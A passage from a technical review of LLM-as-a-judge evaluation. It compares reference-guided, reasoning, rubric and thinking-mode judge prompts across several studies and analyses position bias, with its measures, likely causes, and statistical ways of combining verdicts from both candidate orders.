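*Accuracy, with the share of order flips in brackets, from Zhang and colleagues.*

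On AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences on open-ended instructions, the blind reference made GPT-4 less accurate than no reference, while the revised one made it more accurate. On LLMBar, where most instructions allow less variety in answers, the blind reference did slightly better than the revised one. Extra computation does not fully explain the gains from revision. A majority vote over three runs without a reference scored 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9% on the three sets, although on AlpacaFarm it was only a point behind the revised reference.

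An example in *RevisEval* shows both the appeal and the risk of the method. The instruction is to classify "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. One candidate answers "Happy -> Emotions", leaving out the second word, and the other answers "Emotions". GPT-4's reference, written without seeing either answer, called the two words synonyms. Neither candidate had said this, and the judge picked the incomplete answer. The revised reference was "Emotions", and the judge correctly picked the candidate with that answer. But because the reference was identical to one of the candidates, the reviser had in effect already chosen the winner.

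A reference made by revising a candidate also lacks the protection of one written without seeing either candidate. If the candidate contains a convincing error, the model may keep it. Picking the candidate at random prevents the method from favouring one position across many pairs, but within a single pair the reference is likely to be closer to the candidate that was revised. The method therefore suits open-ended questions better than questions with one right answer.

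A human-written reference, like other fixed references, can be a poor standard for judging a different story, even when it is well written. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 score single story endings and compared the scores with human ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending as the reference, and 0.25 with a revised version of the ending being scored.

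Judges can also use several references. Shi and colleagues gave their 11 judges references from different models, one at a time, and took a majority vote. This raised RefEval's average accuracy on four datasets only from 78.2% to 78.9%. They also put three references in one prompt and asked which candidate was more similar to the set as a whole. Compared with RefEval using one reference, this raised accuracy from 76.7% to 78.1% on the varied questions of MT-Bench but lowered it from 74.9% to 67.4% on the adversarial part of LLMBar.

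## The three formats compared on the same pairs

Several studies have run more than one format on the same pairs with the same judge, which isolates the effect of the format better than comparing numbers across papers, but their rankings of the formats conflict. In the examples below, the effect of asking for reasoning ranged from a 12-point loss in accuracy to a 19-point gain. The most recent example is *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), whose judges include some released that year.

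| Study | Judge and pairs | Baseline | With reasoning | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4, LLMBar | 83.7% | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* | Qwen 3 4B, RewardBench reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Soumik | Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | 74.0% | 87.0% | – |
| BAER, Li and colleagues | Qwen 3-8B, JudgeBench | 58.5% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| BAER, Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 49.6% | 37.4% | – |
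| Subramanian | GPT-5.6, JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% | – |

The column headings mean different things in different studies. "Reasoning" refers to a brief comment in the LLMBar test and to long thinking in the Qwen 3 study. Some of the baselines already include a short explanation. The studies also differ in how they treat ties and unreadable verdicts.

### Rules, explanations and references on LLMBar

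Zeng and colleagues tried the direct-verdict prompt with and without three rules for the judge: put precise execution of the instruction first, mark down responses that contain more or less than the instruction requires, and ignore the order of the candidates. The explanation-first and reference prompts always included these rules.

| Judge | Direct | Direct, rules | Explanation-first, rules | Own reference, rules |
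|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.2% | 83.7% | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 41.5% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 47.7% | 49.2% | 45.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 41.4% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

*Average accuracy over the five parts of LLMBar.*

The rules raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 6.5 points, and adding the reference raised it by another 1.5. The average gives each part of LLMBar the same weight, although the parts range from 46 to 134 pairs. Across all 419 pairs, GPT-4 judged about six more correctly with the reference than with the rules alone. The rules also suit this test unusually well, because LLMBar defines the right candidate as the one that follows the instruction.

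Asking GPT-4 to explain itself first lowered its accuracy in all five parts, by 1.0 to 6.5 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the more polished candidate even more strongly than the direct verdict did. The judge can list more merits for a long, well-organised response, whether or not it answers the question. The researchers did not test explanations without the rules, so the results do not show whether explaining first would have improved on the plain direct verdict.

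The other judges had mixed results with explanations but, like GPT-4, did best with a reference answer they had generated themselves. Their scores are low partly because, for the adversarial parts of the test, the team discarded any pair that a majority of ChatGPT-based verdicts got right.

Each judge was told to answer "in a concise way" when writing its blind reference. That instruction may have helped by itself, because the wrong candidate in LLMBar is often the more elaborate one, so a short reference looks more like the correct candidate. More guidance on using the reference might have increased the gain, as it did for Shi and colleagues with RefEval.

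### Thinking mode, references and rubrics with Qwen 3

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared more formats on RewardBench, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. The references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the judges.

| Prompt or mode | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
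| Baseline | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Reference | 95.1% (1.4×) | 70.3% (1.5×) | 90.0% (1.2×) | 85.7% (1.6×) |
| Rubric | 93.2% (1.2×) | 68.9% (1.3×) | 95.3% (1.3×) | 78.5% (1.3×) |
| Seven examples | 94.3% (9.0×) | 69.4% (7.2×) | 91.7% (7.6×) | 79.2% (8.7×) |
| Thinking mode | 96.1% (1.5×) | 78.8% (1.9×) | 87.7% (1.5×) | 96.1% (2.5×) |

*Accuracy of the 4B judge, with compute relative to the baseline in brackets.*

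Thinking mode helped most on the harder chat and reasoning pairs. On the reasoning pairs, the judge was right with thinking but wrong without it in 16.6% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.7%, so thinking rarely made a correct verdict wrong. On ordinary chat, the two figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so there is little reason to use thinking there.

The baseline judge probably wrote a short explanation instead of giving a direct verdict, because its output took 18% to 30% as much compute as its input, far more than a single letter would need. If so, the 19-point gain on reasoning pairs measures the advantage of long reasoning over short reasoning.

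The compute figures also understate the resources that thinking and references require in practice. They count the arithmetic for the judge's own tokens but not the work of having Claude write the references. They also assign about the same compute to a token the judge writes as to one it reads, although written tokens take longer and usually cost more. On reasoning pairs, thinking raised total compute 2.5 times but output compute more than seven times, so the rise in waiting time and price is likely to exceed 2.5 times.

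The study attributes the rubric's win on safety pairs to its clear criteria. But the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the one for dangerous requests states that the correct behaviour is to refuse. When only one candidate refuses, this reveals the gold label. A developer with a mixture of safe and dangerous requests would first have to work out which rubric to apply. The rubrics for the LLMBar pairs in the harder chat category contain similar hints, such as a warning about responses that solve a neighbouring task, but rubrics still scored 10 points below thinking mode in that category.

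References were less reliable with the smallest judge. At 0.6B, adding a reference lowered accuracy on chat pairs from 64.0% to 57.1%, while thinking raised it to 83.0%. Unreadable verdicts don't explain the drop, because 6.7% of verdicts were unreadable without the reference and none were with it. The model may have confused the reference with the two answers. At 1.7B, references from the same source raised chat accuracy from 86.5% to 91.6%, so a judge seems to need a certain level of ability to use one. Even with thinking, the 0.6B judge scored below 50% on the harder chat pairs and on safety pairs.

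Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split by type of task. They turned thinking on and off in Qwen 3 judges of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Relative to the extra computation, thinking helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge pairs, it helped little and sometimes made the judgments worse.

Their reading of individual cases suggests why. Thinking helps when the judge has to check steps or reconcile several requirements, but changes little when the better candidate is obvious or the question asks for a simple fact. It sometimes does harm, because the judge brings in irrelevant considerations and abandons the right choice.

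The team therefore trained a router, a small decision rule that reads the question and both candidates and chooses whether the judge should think. If r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost in tokens and C is the budget, the router aims to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ C

where E is the average over pairs. New pairs may be harder or costlier than the training pairs, so the training gives extra weight to bad cases. It weights each pair by exp((r̄ − r)/τ) when estimating accuracy and by exp((c − c̄)/τ) when estimating cost, where r̄ and c̄ are averages over the batch. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the worst cases. JEV's escalation method waits for a first verdict before deciding whether to pay for a second, but this router decides before the judge runs at all.

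### How ties affect the ranking

Soumik compared nine strategies by running five judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs between April and June 2025, and published the results in 2026. The baseline prompt asks for reasoning with the verdict, so this study does not test a true direct verdict either. The step-by-step prompt requires an explicit analysis before the verdict.

| Judge | LLMBar accuracy | MT-Bench agreement | Ties on MT-Bench |
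|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% → 87.0% | 58.0% → 65.2% | 98 → 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% → 83.5% | 66.0% → 66.2% | 12 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% → 76.4% | 65.0% → 65.4% | 14 → 42 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% → 70.5% | 65.0% → 66.0% | 14 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% → 83.0% | 63.5% → 65.5% | 17 → 19 |

*Results with the baseline prompt, then with step-by-step analysis, from Soumik.*

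Step-by-step analysis has only one significant effect on LLMBar, a 13-point gain for Claude, which remains significant after correction for 20 comparisons. The evidence for the 7-point gain on MT-Bench is weaker, because that gain remains significant after correction in Soumik's regression table but not in the table of simpler paired tests.

Claude's ties may explain why it gained so much more than the others. With the baseline prompt, it called a tie on almost a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs, and the analysis made it choose a winner on most of them. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so every tie there is an error. If Claude called ties as often on LLMBar, much of its gain came from choosing a winner, and a prompt without a tie option might have achieved part of that gain without the analysis.

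On MT-Bench, 97 of the 400 gold labels are ties. Claude called 98 ties at baseline, but its agreement with people was the lowest of the five judges, so it must often have called ties on the wrong pairs. A judge that calls only 14 ties can match at most 14 of the 97 tied labels, so its agreement can't exceed 79% even if it gets every other pair right.

Under Soumik's rubric, the judge gives scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Used alone, the rubric changed most results by 2 percentage points or less, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%. A prompt that combined the rubric with step-by-step analysis did better on MT-Bench. When each pair was judged in both orders, agreement was higher with the combined prompt than with the minimal prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash (71.0% vs. 68.2%) and Llama (69.5% vs. 68.0%), but about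 a percentage point lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

The highest agreement in the study was 71.0%, at a cost of about $0.001 per pair. Claude's best result was 69.5%, at $0.015 per pair. Soumik also ran a reference-guided prompt, but the paper includes no results for it.

### Reasoning that ends without a verdict

Li and colleagues, in the BAER study, compared existing prompts on four test sets with two 8B judges.

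| Test set | Judge | Direct verdict | Chain of thought | Rubric | Scores, then a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Qwen 3-8B | 81.9% | 82.3% | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1-8B | 75.2% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 3-8B | 58.5% | 66.7% | 31.3% | 36.6% |
| JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-8B | 49.6% | 37.4% | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen 3-8B | 60.1% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 49.1% |
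| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.1-8B | 56.8% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen 3-8B | 91.2% | 89.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1-8B | 62.3% | 56.5% | 49.4% | 52.0% |

*Accuracy with each prompt, from Li and colleagues.*

Chain of thought helped Qwen on JudgeBench, where the judge has to verify answers, and had small effects elsewhere. It hurt Llama on all four test sets. Llama scored 37.4% on JudgeBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a cause other than poor judgment.

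Unreadable outputs probably caused Llama's drop on JudgeBench with chain of thought. Li and colleagues count these outputs as errors, and chain of thought produced a readable verdict on 74.8% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and test set. If the lowest figure is for Llama on JudgeBench, half of its readable verdicts were right, about the same as with the direct prompt, and the whole drop came from unreadable outputs. A retry or a stricter output format could fix that, but neither would fix an explanation that favours the wrong candidate, as GPT-4's did on LLMBar. Several of the rubric scores are also far below 50% and may have the same cause.

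BAER's own scores warrant more caution than these rows. The system combines or selects among the prompts using models trained on labelled pairs, and it scored 99.7% on HH-RLHF with Llama and 91.1% with Qwen. Zeng and colleagues cite human agreement of 66% and 63% on two other human-preference datasets, so even an excellent judge should disagree with many such labels. A near-perfect score suggests that the system had some clue to the labels other than the quality of the responses.

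Li and colleagues also calculate the accuracy a judge would reach if it could always pick a prompt that gave the right verdict. It is 95.4% for Qwen and 96.2% for Llama, which they take as evidence that the models can produce the correct judgments. But a high figure is almost guaranteed with nine methods and only two possible verdicts. Nine independent coin flips would include at least one correct verdict on 99.8% of pairs.

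### Judges released in 2026

Subramanian compared direct verdicts with thinking mode in GPT-5.6 and in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The same study tested the reference format with 14 decision models, which work like JEV and include a newer version of it. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer to each question, and each decision model checked separately whether each response's final answer agreed with it.

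| Judge | Change | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Thinking on | 84.4% → 93.1% | 87.8% → 89.6% | 82.7% → 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Thinking on | 65.6% → 84.0% | 67.3% → 84.7% | 72.3% → 85.0% |
| JEV 1.14 | Reference added | 82.3% → 91.4% | – | 81.7% → 75.4% |
| d1-ultra | Reference added | 84.6% → 93.4% | – | 86.7% → 79.1% |
| Kev-4B | Reference added | 66.6% → 88.0% | – | 57.3% → 68.5% |

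*Accuracy before and after the change, from Subramanian. On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four responses.*

Thinking still helps a strong judge when it has to verify answers. GPT-5.6 gained almost 9 points on JudgeBench but under 2 on LLMBar, where its direct verdicts were already good. The small model gained at least 17 points on both. Neither judge did worse on LLMBar after thinking, unlike GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4 wrote a brief explanation rather than thinking at length.

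Qwen3.5-4B's thinking results are less precise than the others. Subramanian ran them in only one order, and the program had to cut the reasoning short and force an answer for 26% to 63% of verdicts, depending on the test set.

Adding a reference answer raised the accuracy of all 14 decision models on JudgeBench. Eleven of them reached 90.3% to 93.4%, within sampling error of GPT-5.6 with thinking. On RewardBench 2, the same method lowered the accuracy of the four strongest decision models and raised that of the other ten. Checking whether final answers agree with the reference works well when a question has one correct answer, as in JudgeBench. On more open questions, it leaves out other things the judge would have noticed about the responses, and a stronger judge would have noticed more.

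Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are the same size, so we can roughly compare giving a small judge a reference with letting it think. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B scored 88.0% with the reference and Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with thinking, which is not a significant difference. On a laptop GPU, the median judgment took 117 seconds for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking and 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B, not including the call that writes the reference.

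That extra call costs less per judgment when more responses share the reference. In a test of picking the best of 16 responses to a question, one GPT-5.6 reference and 16 JEV checks cost $0.0051 and picked a correct response 90.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 with thinking cost $0.0827 and picked a correct response 91.2% of the time. In a single pair, the reference's cost is split between only two responses, so the saving would be smaller.

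## Position bias and judging in both orders

Many of the studies above have the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the candidates the second time, because a judge may prefer a candidate for its position in the prompt.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each reply with seven points. Both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5 adds dress code and language, and Vicuna adds meetings and communication style. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 chose it as more detailed and wider in range, citing dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 chose that one for the same reasons, citing forms of address, eye contact and communication style. Neither list is wider than the other, but in each order GPT-4 noticed only what the later answer left out.

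### Three measures

One flip like this could be chance. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) use three measures to separate chance from bias. Their study has the same main title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges*.

Repetition stability covers repeated runs of the same prompt. For each prompt, it takes the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, then averages over the N prompts:

RS = (1/N) Σ (runs with the most common verdict on prompt j) / (all runs of prompt j)

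A judge that answers A, A and B on three runs of the same prompt gives its most common answer 2/3 of the time. Measuring this matters because a judge whose answers vary between runs can also change its verdict when the order is swapped, even without position bias. Suppose a judge picks the better candidate with probability 0.9 in either order. It has no position bias, but its verdicts in the two orders match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

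Position consistency is the consistency measure defined earlier. A tie in both orders also counts as consistent, but a win in one order and a tie in the other does not.

Preference fairness gives the direction of the flips. Let p be the number of flips towards the first position and r the number towards the second. The raw score is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

and the team rescales it so that −1 means every pair flips towards the first position and 1 means every pair flips towards the second. The formula is simpler than it looks. Since r² − p² = (r − p)(r + p), the raw score is just r − p, and with the rescaling it becomes (r − p)/n for n pairs. A judge with 30 flips towards the first position and 10 towards the second in 100 pairs scores −0.20. A score of 0 can mean that the judge never flips, or that it flips often and equally in both directions.

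### Results from 2023

On the 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time and Claude-v1 23.8%. In the 28 pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed, it favoured the first position 24 times and the second four times, a split too uneven to be explained by chance. This gives GPT-4 a preference fairness score of −0.25. Claude-v1 scored −0.75, which indicates a stronger bias toward the first position.

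This is a hard test because the same model wrote both answers, and people sometimes cannot tell which is better either. Zheng and colleagues also found large differences between types of question.

| Category | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
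| STEM knowledge | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Judges were most consistent across the two orders on questions with one right answer. Their verdicts could still be wrong, because a judge can make the same arithmetic mistake in both orders.

The quality gap between the candidates matters even more. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% (79 of 80) with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. A developer who tests a judge on pairs of very unequal quality will therefore see almost no position bias, and may then use the judge to compare two versions of the same chatbot, where the bias is worst.

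Shi, Ma and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and over 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, it compared ten models with a human baseline. The researchers also ran a sample of prompts three times each with output randomness set high, and concluded that capable judges' flips do not come from random variation. The same judge could favour the first position on one task and the second on another.

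The study looked for what predicts position bias by adding and removing variables in a regression. The length of the texts had very little influence, and the quality gap between the candidates had a strong one. Part of the second result is built into the measure, however. The team calculates quality from the judge's own verdicts:

win rate = [consistent wins + ½ (consistent ties + flips)] / n

quality gap = |win rate − ½|

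Each verdict that flips when the order is swapped pulls the win rate towards 0.5, so a judge that is consistent on 60% of the pairs cannot record a win rate more than 0.30 from 0.5, however different the candidates are. The three GPT-3.5 match-ups are cleaner evidence because their differences in strength come from the choice of opponents.

The 15 judges often had similar overall consistency but flipped on different pairs. They also flipped more often on pairs they disagreed about, so disagreement within a panel can help find the pairs that need a second look.

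### Possible causes

Zheng and colleagues suspect two causes, the training data and the left-to-right design of language models, but they tested neither. In a left-to-right model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first candidate can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. GPT-4's verdicts on the etiquette answers seem to fit this explanation, with the first answer serving as a checklist for the second. People show position biases too, and a model could pick these up from training on their writing and votes.

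A model's design may explain why order matters, but it can't explain which position the model favours. The same GPT-3.5 model favoured the first position under the default prompt and the second when the prompt included three sample judgments. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tends to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second, yet on the 80 pairs the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT strongly favoured the first. A claim that a model prefers the first answer therefore holds only for a given prompt and set of questions.

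The evidence that training matters is stronger. Training Vicuna-13B on human votes raised its consistency from 15.0% to 65.0% without changing its architecture. At most 22.5 of those 50 percentage points came from eliminating unreadable verdicts, so the rest must come from choices that changed less often when the candidates were swapped. This doesn't show what in a model's original training creates the bias. Some of the bias may also be a preference for the letter A, which labels the first candidate in most prompts.

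### Do newer judges still have it?

Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models. Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs of identical responses, where any choice other than a tie must come from position. For each judge, the shares of choices for the first and second responses differed by at most 0.04, or two pairs in 50. Soumik suggests that better training has removed the problem since 2023.

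But the 2023 judges also passed this test, including Claude-v1, which was strongly biased on near-equal pairs. A judge can recognise a repeated text without weighing its merits, but it can't use that shortcut on two different answers of similar quality.

Soumik's own results on real pairs do contain flips. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the study recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed.

| Judge | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Lead of first over second, one order | Lead, both orders |
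|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 34 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 14 | 67 | 24 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 41 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 20 | 9 |

*Verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs, calculated from Soumik's counts. The lead is the number of wins for the candidate listed first minus the number for the other.*

The extra ties imply that the verdict changed with the order for at least 8% to 17% of pairs. With one order, every judge gave the first-listed candidate 20 to 41 more wins than the other, while the human labels gave it only 13 more. Judging in both orders brought the lead close to 13 for all five judges, so the excess came largely from position. Soumik separates "position bias", measured on identical pairs, from "position sensitivity", which appears on real pairs and is therefore the relevant measure when comparing real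 responses.

Soumik cites a finding that greatly overstates position bias. The first version of the JudgeSense benchmark, since withdrawn, reported that eight of nine judges always chose A on pairwise tasks. That version placed the correct candidate first in every pair, so a perfect judge would also have chosen A every time.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present every pair in the rebuilt benchmark in both orders. They tested 25 judges, many of them released in 2026, on 130 pairs of chatbot responses and 250 pairs of passages from medical papers. The median judge chose A 50.4% of the time on the responses and 51.8% on the passages. The highest rate was 60.0%. The lowest was 4.5%, from a Claude Sonnet model, but that model gave unreadable output on 43% of its prompts, so its rate is little evidence of position bias.

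A rate near 50% is good news for averages over many pairs, but it does not rule out flips on single ones. With two allowed verdicts, a consistent pair yields one A and one B, a flip towards the first position yields two As, and a flip towards the second yields none. The share of As is therefore

½ + ½ × (share of flips towards first − share of flips towards second)

If a judge picks the answer shown first in 60.0% of its verdicts across both orders, the pairs where it picks the first position both times outnumber those where it picks the second both times by 20% of all pairs. At 50%, these two kinds of flip are equally common, but there could be none or many.

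The same caution applies to *Reliability without Validity*, which measured position bias on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
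| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

*Eight of the 21 judges. The measure has no sign, so it does not reveal which position a judge favours.*

The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which reason before answering, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They conclude that small and cheap models are the most biased, but GPT-5.4-mini scored far lower than GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had passed Soumik's test on identical answers, had the second-highest bias of the 21 models. A judge that scores near zero can still change its verdict when the answers are swapped. On a different set of pairs, Yin and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 consistent only 87.4% of the time.

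Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with a reliability above 0.95. A judge that always picks the first candidate would score perfectly on that measure, so rerunning a prompt can't replace swapping the candidates. Repeatability is still worth checking because some judges are less consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same preference prompt twice, Llama 3.3-70B repeated its verdict every time, GLM-5.2 88.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 82.7%. Some of the mismatches were due to unreadable output.

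Smaller judges can be much less consistent. On 1,120 pairs of answers from Feng and colleagues' SAGE test, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%.

The most recent results come from *BayesJudge* (October 2026), which tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order of the summaries on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs, choosing the second position on 68 and the first on 38. Haiku's position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041, so a test on chatbot answers would not have predicted its behaviour on summaries.

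GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position on SummEval too, by 273 pairs to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. If each set of responses came first about equally often, the model leaned in opposite directions on the two tests. GPT-4.1-mini chose the first response on 17 of the 29 questions, which is within the range of chance.

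None of these studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. The strongest judges they cover have far less position bias than those of 2023, but the bias varies too much between judges, and between tasks for the same judge, for a developer to assume that a new model has little of it.

### Separating merit from order

When a judge returns probabilities, the two orders make it possible to estimate how much of a verdict comes from the candidate and how much from its position. Suppose the judge gives a candidate 0.70 when it stands first and 0.45 when it stands second. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)), which gives 0.85 and −0.20. Assume that each figure is the candidate's merit m relative to its rival, plus an order effect o when it stands first and minus o when it stands second:

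m + o = 0.85

m − o = −0.20

Half the sum gives m = 0.32, and half the difference gives o = 0.52. Without the order effect, the candidate would have a 0.58 probability of winning, so the judge slightly prefers it, but position affects the verdict more than merit does.

The verdict flips whenever the order effect is larger than the merit. If a stronger candidate has a merit of 2 and the order effect stays at 0.52, the judge gives it a probability of 0.93 when it is shown first and 0.81 when it is shown second, so it wins both times. An order effect of constant size would produce many flips on close pairs and almost none on pairs with a large gap in merit, which is the pattern Zheng and colleagues found.

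Statisticians added such a term to the Bradley-Terry model in the 1970s, as *DIAL* (2026) recounts. *DIAL* first estimates the order effect, then fits the corrected verdicts of several judges to a limited number of human comparisons. Any such model is weakest in assuming that the order effect stays the same. For a single pair, two numbers always yield an exact m and o, so they can't show that the model is wrong. Across many pairs, a single order effect per judge fits poorly if the judge favours the first answer on writing and the second on maths, or the reverse. Shi, Ma and colleagues found that judges can vary in this way.

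### Rules for combining two orders

The remedy that needs the least compute is to show each pair once, in random order. Each verdict is still as biased as before, but over many pairs neither side gains from its position. Zheng and colleagues recommend this only for large samples. Test sets need at least this much randomisation. RewardBench stores the preferred response first in every pair, so *Reliability without Validity* randomised the order before testing its judges. Otherwise, a judge with a strong bias towards the first position would have scored well.

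Zheng and colleagues used the stricter rule of declaring a tie unless the same candidate wins in both orders, which requires two calls per pair. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, developers also widely use this rule when producing preference data for training.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders keeps more information. In the example above, the candidate wins with an average of 0.575, even though the most likely verdict changed with the order. Averaging can add many points of accuracy for a small judge, as the results for direct verdicts showed.

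Averaging the two orders can also understate how strongly a judge prefers one response, a problem that *OSCAR* (2026) examines. Suppose that, in log-odds, a candidate's merit contributes 1 to the judge's preference and its position adds or subtracts 3. The judge prefers the candidate with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. Merit alone would give 0.73. The average still picks the right winner, because the order effect is equal and opposite in the two orders, but it makes the judge look almost indifferent. Compared with a model that includes the order effect, averaged scores on one dataset captured only 54% of Llama-4-Scout's ability to separate better responses from worse ones, and 71% of gemma-3n-E4B's. On another dataset, Mixtral-8x7B rose from second-to-last of 20 judges to 15th once the model included position. A developer who weights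 several judges by how well they discriminate may therefore give too little weight to a judge with a strong but correctable bias.

A developer can also send the flipped pairs to another call that reads both explanations and makes the final decision. In the etiquette example, the explanations would show that each answer has two topics the other lacks. But the call's prompt also has to present the explanations in some order, so the bias can return. Reviewing verdicts isn't guaranteed to help either. When Yin and colleagues had judges reconsider their verdicts for position bias, gpt-oss-120b became slightly less consistent. A stronger model is probably safer for this call than the same judge.

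These rules don't change the judge itself, but training can. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for giving the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders. It needs both rewards because a judge trained only for consistency could earn the full reward by always choosing the longer response.

### What a tie on a flip costs

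The strict rule can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose every pair in a test has a clear winner, and a judge picks the right candidate in both orders on 70% of pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders on 10%, and changes its pick when the order changes on 20%. A single run is right on about half of that last group, and so on about 80% of all pairs.

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
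| One order | 70 + ½ × 20 | 80% |
| Tie on a flip, no credit | 70 | 70% |
| Tie on a flip, half credit | 70 + ½ × 20 | 80% |
| Another call, right on three quarters of flips | 70 + ¾ × 20 | 85% |
| Drop the flipped pairs | 70 / (70 + 10) | 87.5% of the remaining pairs |

The judge is the same in every row. If ties earn no credit, counting flipped verdicts as ties lowers its accuracy by half the share of flipped pairs, because a single order would have judged half of those pairs correctly. Using another call to decide the flipped pairs would do no better than a single order if that call were right on only half of them.

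The losses Soumik found on LLMBar fit this account. On MT-Bench, where some human labels are ties, the same rule helped every judge.

| Judge | LLMBar | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% → 62.3% | 65.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% → 76.0% | 66.0% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% → 60.0% | 65.0% → 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% → 70.0% | 58.0% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% → 78.5% | 63.5% → 68.2% |

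*Accuracy with one order, then with both orders and a tie on a flip, from Soumik.*

If verdicts that change with the order are right half the time in a single order, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points implies that it flipped on about 22% of the LLMBar pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of 1.5 points implies about 3%. Soumik advises against swapping on such tests because it discards correct verdicts. But it also discards about as many wrong ones, which the scoring doesn't count as an improvement. Swapping also reveals how often GPT-4o's choice depended on the order, which the figure of 73.4% doesn't show.

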